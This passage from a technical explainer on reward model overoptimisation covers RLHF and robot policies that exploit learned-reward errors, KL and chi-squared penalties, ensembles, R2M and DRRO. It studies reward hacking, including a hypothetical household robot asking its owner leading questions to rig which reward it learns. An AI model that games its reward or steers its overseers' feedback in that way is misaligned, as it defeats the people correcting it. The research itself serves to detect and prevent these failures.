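The easy comparisons make up 83% of the total, so the average stays high even though Robometer's scores barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer. Its scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer but not which drawer was named. A person watching the video would see at once that the wrong drawer had been opened, so this is an error in the reward model.

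It may seem strange that wrong-drawer failures increased when Robometer scored them no higher than successes. The exact solution for a KL penalty explains why. When β is large, its weight e^(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so the probability of an outcome changes by a factor of about

1 + (average score of that outcome − average score of all attempts)/β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, even if another outcome scores higher. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61. The average across all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved little and scored low.

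For example, suppose each attempt gets the average score for its outcome, which is 0.18 for failures other than wrong-drawer ones. With β = 0.5, the exact solution raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The trained policies changed in much the same way, turning attempts that went nowhere into both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

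Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each decoy stack replaced a correct one, and the effect of training depended on which of the two scored higher. In one arrangement of the cubes, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the researchers predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to zero.

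Harder optimisation can still reduce true reward. In a separate experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing a different robot movement. In two runs with GRPO, the policy concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53.

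#### The same policy with a different reward

If the score for opening the wrong drawer causes the problem, a reward that scores that action low should prevent it. Luo and colleagues tested this with a task-specific verifier, a small classifier trained to recognise whether the robot had opened the middle drawer. They fitted it to 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures, including attempts by earlier policies trained on learned rewards.

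This test started from a different policy, which succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. Its earlier training had already used learned rewards, including Robometer. The verifier gave this policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12, so by the same reasoning these failures were expected to become rarer.

| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
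|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The small decreases in the last column are within the margin of error, so the verifier prevented the increase but did not clearly reduce the failures. Multiplying the verifier's score by Robometer's gave almost the same results as the verifier alone, which suggests that Robometer added little to the verifier.

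The verifier had an advantage over Robometer because it only had to recognise one outcome in one scene, and the simulator labelled its training data correctly. But the stacking task needed a separate verifier with new labels, whereas Robometer can score a new task from the video and a written instruction.

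## Countermeasures and how far they work

The drawer verifier worked because the simulator could label every attempt correctly. Developers without such labels can limit how far optimisation moves the policy, or try to make the reward model more accurate on the behaviour the policy is moving towards.

### The KL penalty

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which subtracts β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the average predicted reward. To see why π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z is the best policy under this penalty, collect both terms under one logarithm, which turns the objective into

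β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

β ln Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

An excellent response and an overrated one with the same score get the same boost from e^(r/β), so the penalty can't reduce the overrated response's gain without also reducing the excellent one's.

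That limit still has some value. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality to relate the reward model's error to the divergence. If h(y) is the size of the error on response y, then for any positive number λ,

average of h under π ≤ (1/λ) × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln(average of e^(λh) under π_ref)]

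In the example with responses A, B and D, the only error is 6 points on D, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand samples. With λ = 1, the last term is 0.34. The policy with β = 1 has moved 0.18 nats from the reference policy, so its average error is at most 0.51, and the actual value is 0.17. The policy with β = 0.5 has moved 2.39 nats, so its average error is at most 2.72, and the actual value is 2.50. If the errors have a heavy tail, the last term is infinite and the inequality gives no limit on the average error. This is consistent with the theorem that predicted reward can then grow without limit at almost no divergence.

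Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several penalty strengths and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the gold reward settle earlier on that curve but didn't raise the curve, so they compare the effect to early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had a higher predicted reward than the unpenalised one but the same gold reward, so the extra predicted reward was all error.

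PPO also keeps each new policy close to a recent one, which slows the drift from the starting policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why. They warn that the whole result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from a single set-up.

If the result holds more widely, the penalty is still useful to a developer who can't see the true reward, because a run without it keeps drifting instead of settling. The developer must choose β without knowing where the true reward peaks, but the number of comparisons gives some guidance on how much divergence to allow.

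### Penalising rare responses more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so the chi-squared divergence rises much faster when a policy makes a rare response common.

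Their reason for preferring it starts from what a developer can measure, which is how well predicted reward correlates with true reward on the reference policy's own responses. Call this correlation ρ, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Predicted reward is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error, where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. When the policy changes, the average of such an error can rise by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Subtracting the largest possible error from the gain in predicted reward gives

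gain in true reward ≥ [gain in predicted reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)] / ρ

The errors can depend on the true reward, and they can have fairly heavy tails as long as their variance is finite.

The exact solution changes too. With a penalty of λχ², it is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × [1 + (r(y) − r̄) / 2λ]

where r̄ is the reference policy's average predicted reward. (The formula holds until some response's probability reaches zero.) Probability now grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the example with A, B and D, where ρ is 0.93, this makes a large difference:

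| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.96 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.39 | 172 | −0.83 | −0.81 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.04 | +0.35 | +0.48 |

In the last row, A's probability has just reached zero, B's is 99.2% and D's is 0.8%. The true reward is 0.98, while no strength of KL penalty raises it above about 0.65. The example favours the chi-squared penalty because its one bad response is so rare. Even here, if λ falls to about 0.009, D becomes common enough to bring the true reward back to its starting value.

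The contrast is even larger in the heavy-tailed example, where the policy that multiplied its predicted reward by eleven has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, so it could be small for a car that matches a safe driver's actions at nearly every step but turns off the road once and spends the rest of the trip in a field. They report that the new penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one in four settings, including RLHF. It is harder to apply, because an algorithm can read action probabilities directly from the policy but has to estimate how often the policy visits each state. The guarantee also weakens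 quickly as ρ falls.

### Collecting feedback during training

Both penalties limit how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but they don't correct them. Training the reward model on further comparisons can correct them, provided that the comparisons cover the policy's current behavior.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether it helps to collect comparisons throughout training. They trained some agents with comparisons spread over the run and others with the same number collected entirely at the beginning. In both cases, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. The agents with only early comparisons did poorly, because the reward model learned only part of the true reward and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the ball went back and forth in the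 same pattern indefinitely. An untrained agent loses most of its points, so the clips compared at the start probably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones.

#### An estimate of what each round adds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining. In one round, a policy that moves a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) has a gold reward of d(α − β ln d), where β is a fitted coefficient and not the strength of a penalty. Suppose the developer divides the distance into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Every round then adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and k rounds add up to

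d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The retraining adds βd ln k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 0.90 when d is about 4.5. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 1.52, and four rounds give 2.14. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.62.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each retrained reward model must be as good for the current policy as the original was for the starting one. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues based on single runs where d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. They note that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it would predict unlimited reward, which is impossible, if the distance were divided into ever shorter rounds.

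Retraining leaves α alone, so by this account it doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the AlpacaFarm set-up. Overoptimisation decreased from one round to the next, consistent with the estimate, and the gains became smaller. But the result depended on where each round's policy started. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had already overoptimised. The estimate doesn't account for this damage because it assumes every round starts afresh from a sound policy.

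#### Updating the prompt or the parameters

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also found overoptimisation hard to reverse. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger model, Claude Opus, stood in for the human expert and gave a score and written reasons. A copy of the model being trained served as the reward model.

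Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and asked how much of each a cheaper procedure could recover.

| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, stopped near the best point | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
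| Updated by fine-tuning | about 80% with 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The prompt updates gave the reward model a new scoring guide or examples of the expert's judgements. Nearly all of the benefit from new scoring guides came from the first one. After a period of optimisation, the reward model generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start, even with a fresh prompt. For research plans, prompt updates did no better than leaving the reward model unchanged.

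Because damage was hard to undo, the expert in the prompt-based procedure made about 100 judgements every 50 training steps to check whether the true score had begun to fall. The expert spent most of their time on these checks and on choosing between candidate prompts. The fine-tuned reward models were more robust and needed only updates at fixed intervals. Those trained on the expert's full reasoning were harder to exploit than those trained on the scores alone.

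The comparison between prompts and fine-tuning is informative because both were tested with the same policy, task and expert. The percentages are less informative because the expert is a language model, and the policy that defines 100% was trained on that expert's scores. Anything that policy gained by exploiting the expert's errors therefore counts as performance.

Continuing feedback also protects only the policy that receives it, which is why relearning could still fail in HalfCheetah.

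### When the agent can influence what is learned

An agent whose behaviour affects the feedback that determines its reward may be able to earn more by changing the reward function than by doing the task better. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, within a single lifetime.

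Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the kitchen or the garden tidied. It can earn 10 points if the goal is the kitchen but only 2 if it is the garden, which is harder. If the robot asks a neutral question, its expected reward is 6 points. If it asks "You'd like the kitchen done, wouldn't you?", the owner says yes 90% of the time, and the expected reward rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 9.2. A robot that maximises whatever reward it ends up with will ask the leading question.

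The robot would ask the leading question even if doing so lost it 1 point whichever room the owner really wanted tidied, because it would still expect 8.2 points. Yet this choice is worse than the neutral question whether the owner wants the kitchen or the garden tidied. Armstrong and colleagues show that such agents can make choices that are worse under every reward they might be learning. They can also refuse to learn if the answer might commit them to the harder task.

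The paper defines two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is "unriggable" if no behaviour by the agent can change, on average, which reward it expects to learn. The robot's process is riggable because asking the leading question raises the chance of learning "kitchen" from 50% to 90%. A process is "uninfluenceable" if it learns about facts that the agent's actions don't alter, such as what the owner wanted before the robot spoke. The robot would then treat a "yes" to a leading question as weak evidence. Averaged over both possible answers, its belief would stay at 50%, so it would gain nothing by steering the owner's answer. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

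The standard way of training language models gives the policy much less incentive to do this, because each update raises the score from the current reward model and gives no credit for scores from later versions. The problem would be more serious for an agent that plans across updates. It also arises only if the training process treats raters' answers as though the agent had no part in producing them, as fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to whatever raters choose does.

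### Updating a reward model without new judgements

Collecting new comparisons takes time and money. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which updates the reward model throughout training without new comparisons.

The paper illustrates the need for R2M with an ordinary reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy learned to keep apologising, and training collapsed. The example doesn't show R2M preventing the collapse.

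In R2M, a small attention network extracts information from the policy's internal activations and mixes it with the reward model's representation of the response. At first the mixture is almost entirely the reward model's representation, but the policy's share grows during training. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as preferred and rejected, and trains the attention network and the scoring layer on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so this training takes little compute.

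An additional loss is meant to stop the scores within a group from becoming nearly equal. It lowers the entropy of the scores after standardising them to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Because of the standardising, multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss. It falls only when their relative spacing changes, for instance when one response's score moves away from the others.

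The next table compares reward models used with the same algorithm, RLOO. The dialogue figures are length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
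| Scoring layer updated, no activations | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The policy's activations seem to matter, because updating the scoring layer without them helped much less in dialogue and made results worse in summarisation. With random noise in place of the activations, the Llama policy reached 25.4%, below the result with a frozen reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

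R2M may not solve the problem in the apology example, because its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, with no human labels to correct them. If the reward model scores an apology highest, the apology becomes the preferred response in the next pair, and the update strengthens the mistake unless the activations happen to change the ranking. R2M also moved the policies further from the reference policy than RLOO did alone. The paper takes this as a sign that the reward model withstands harder optimisation, and the higher win rates support that for the runs it reports. But a win rate at the end of training doesn't show how much further the policy could move before true reward fell.

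### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another way to use existing comparisons better is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues averaged several models in 2017. They also tested a single model, but they chose the comparisons at random in that test, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using several models.

Averaging was enough to keep new agents out of the unjudged room in the two-room grid. It can fail if one model's error is large enough. Pessimistic methods go further and lower the score wherever the models disagree. They either use the lowest score from any model or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five reward models all give the good response B a score of about 1, and consider two sets of scores for the bad response D:

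| Five scores for D | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 1, −1, −3 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.2 |
| 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

In the first row, an agent that maximises the average would choose D, while one that maximises either pessimistic score would choose B. In the second row, all the models make the same error, so every method chooses D.

Coste and colleagues tested these methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using labels from a gold reward model. For best-of-n, the two pessimistic scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the gold reward by up to 70%. For PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering the gold reward. The penalty worked better here than it did for Gao and colleagues, who used a single reward model.

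Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that were equally accurate on ordinary test data could disagree considerably about the responses of an optimised policy. Ensembles made use of these disagreements and outperformed single models. They worked better when each member started from a separately pretrained language model than when the members differed only in their fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking persisted even in the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

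The two papers are compatible. Disagreement reveals errors that arise by chance in one model's training, the kind in the table's first row. But if all the comparisons favour long answers, every model fitted to them will learn to do the same, and adding models to the ensemble won't help. The process reward models whose scores all rose while the agent's success rate fell seem to be an example.

Pessimism can also reject good responses. An excellent answer unlike any that people have compared will produce disagreement too, which lowers its score just as it lowers D's. Pessimism therefore makes the policy safer partly by giving up unusual answers, which are one reason to use reinforcement learning.

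### Planning for the worst regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that standard pessimism protects the wrong quantity. They imagine an adversary who can change the predicted rewards for a prompt by a total of δ points, divided among the responses in any way.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the policy with the best average reward after the adversary's worst change. The adversary does the most damage by lowering the score of the response that the policy gives most often, so DRO maximises

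average predicted reward − δ × (probability of the most common response)

Distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) instead makes the worst possible regret as small as it can. Regret is large when the policy neglects a response that turns out to be the best one, so the adversary raises the score of a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. DRRO maximises

average predicted reward − max over y of [r(y) − δπ(y)]

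For three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a budget δ of 2, DRO splits the probability equally between the top two, while DRRO gives the top response 75% and the middle one 25%. If the scores are right, the average reward is 1.75 with DRRO and 1.5 with DRO. The paper proves that DRRO never does worse than DRO as long as the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong.

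That assumption excludes the cases that do the most harm. With scores of 0, 1 and 4 for A, B and D and a budget of 6, the adversary could turn the predicted rewards into exactly the true ones. DRO gives each response a third of the probability, for a true reward of −0.33. DRRO gives D 83% and B 17%, for a true reward of −1.5. DRRO is slow to abandon an overrated response because it guards against missing a good one. This is sensible by its own standard, since the adversary could also raise D's score to 10, and a policy that had neglected D would then have an even larger regret.

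In practice, no one can list every response, so the algorithm runs GRPO and adds a bonus to the rewards. Within each group of sampled responses, the bonus favours high-scoring responses that the policy is unlikely to give. The budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the two diverge.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters to compare the method with others. The reward model matched a larger gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The rewards in the table are gains over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

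| Method | Highest gold reward | Predicted reward at that point | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

DRRO reached the highest gold reward, and DRO did worse than plain PPO, which supports the claim that ordinary pessimism can be too cautious. However, DRRO's lead over GRPO is modest and depends on how the bonus is distributed. A simpler version of DRRO, which gave the whole bonus to one response in each group, reached a gold reward of only 1.17. Even at DRRO's best point, predicted reward exceeded gold reward by 1.10, only slightly less than the 1.15 for PPO.

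The ensembles also did worse than PPO, unlike those tested by Coste and colleagues. The two sets of numbers can't be compared directly because they come from different models, data and gold rewards. An ensemble's results also depend on how much its members differ and how strongly the method penalises disagreement. None of the methods in the table used an explicit KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found to work well with an ensemble.

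The DRRO experiments also relied on the gold reward model, which a developer wouldn't have. The experimenters used it to estimate the initial budget and tune the remaining settings, and the table reports each method at the point where its gold reward was highest. Someone training on real human preferences would have to choose the budget and the stopping point without those measurements, or pay people to judge enough responses during training to estimate them.
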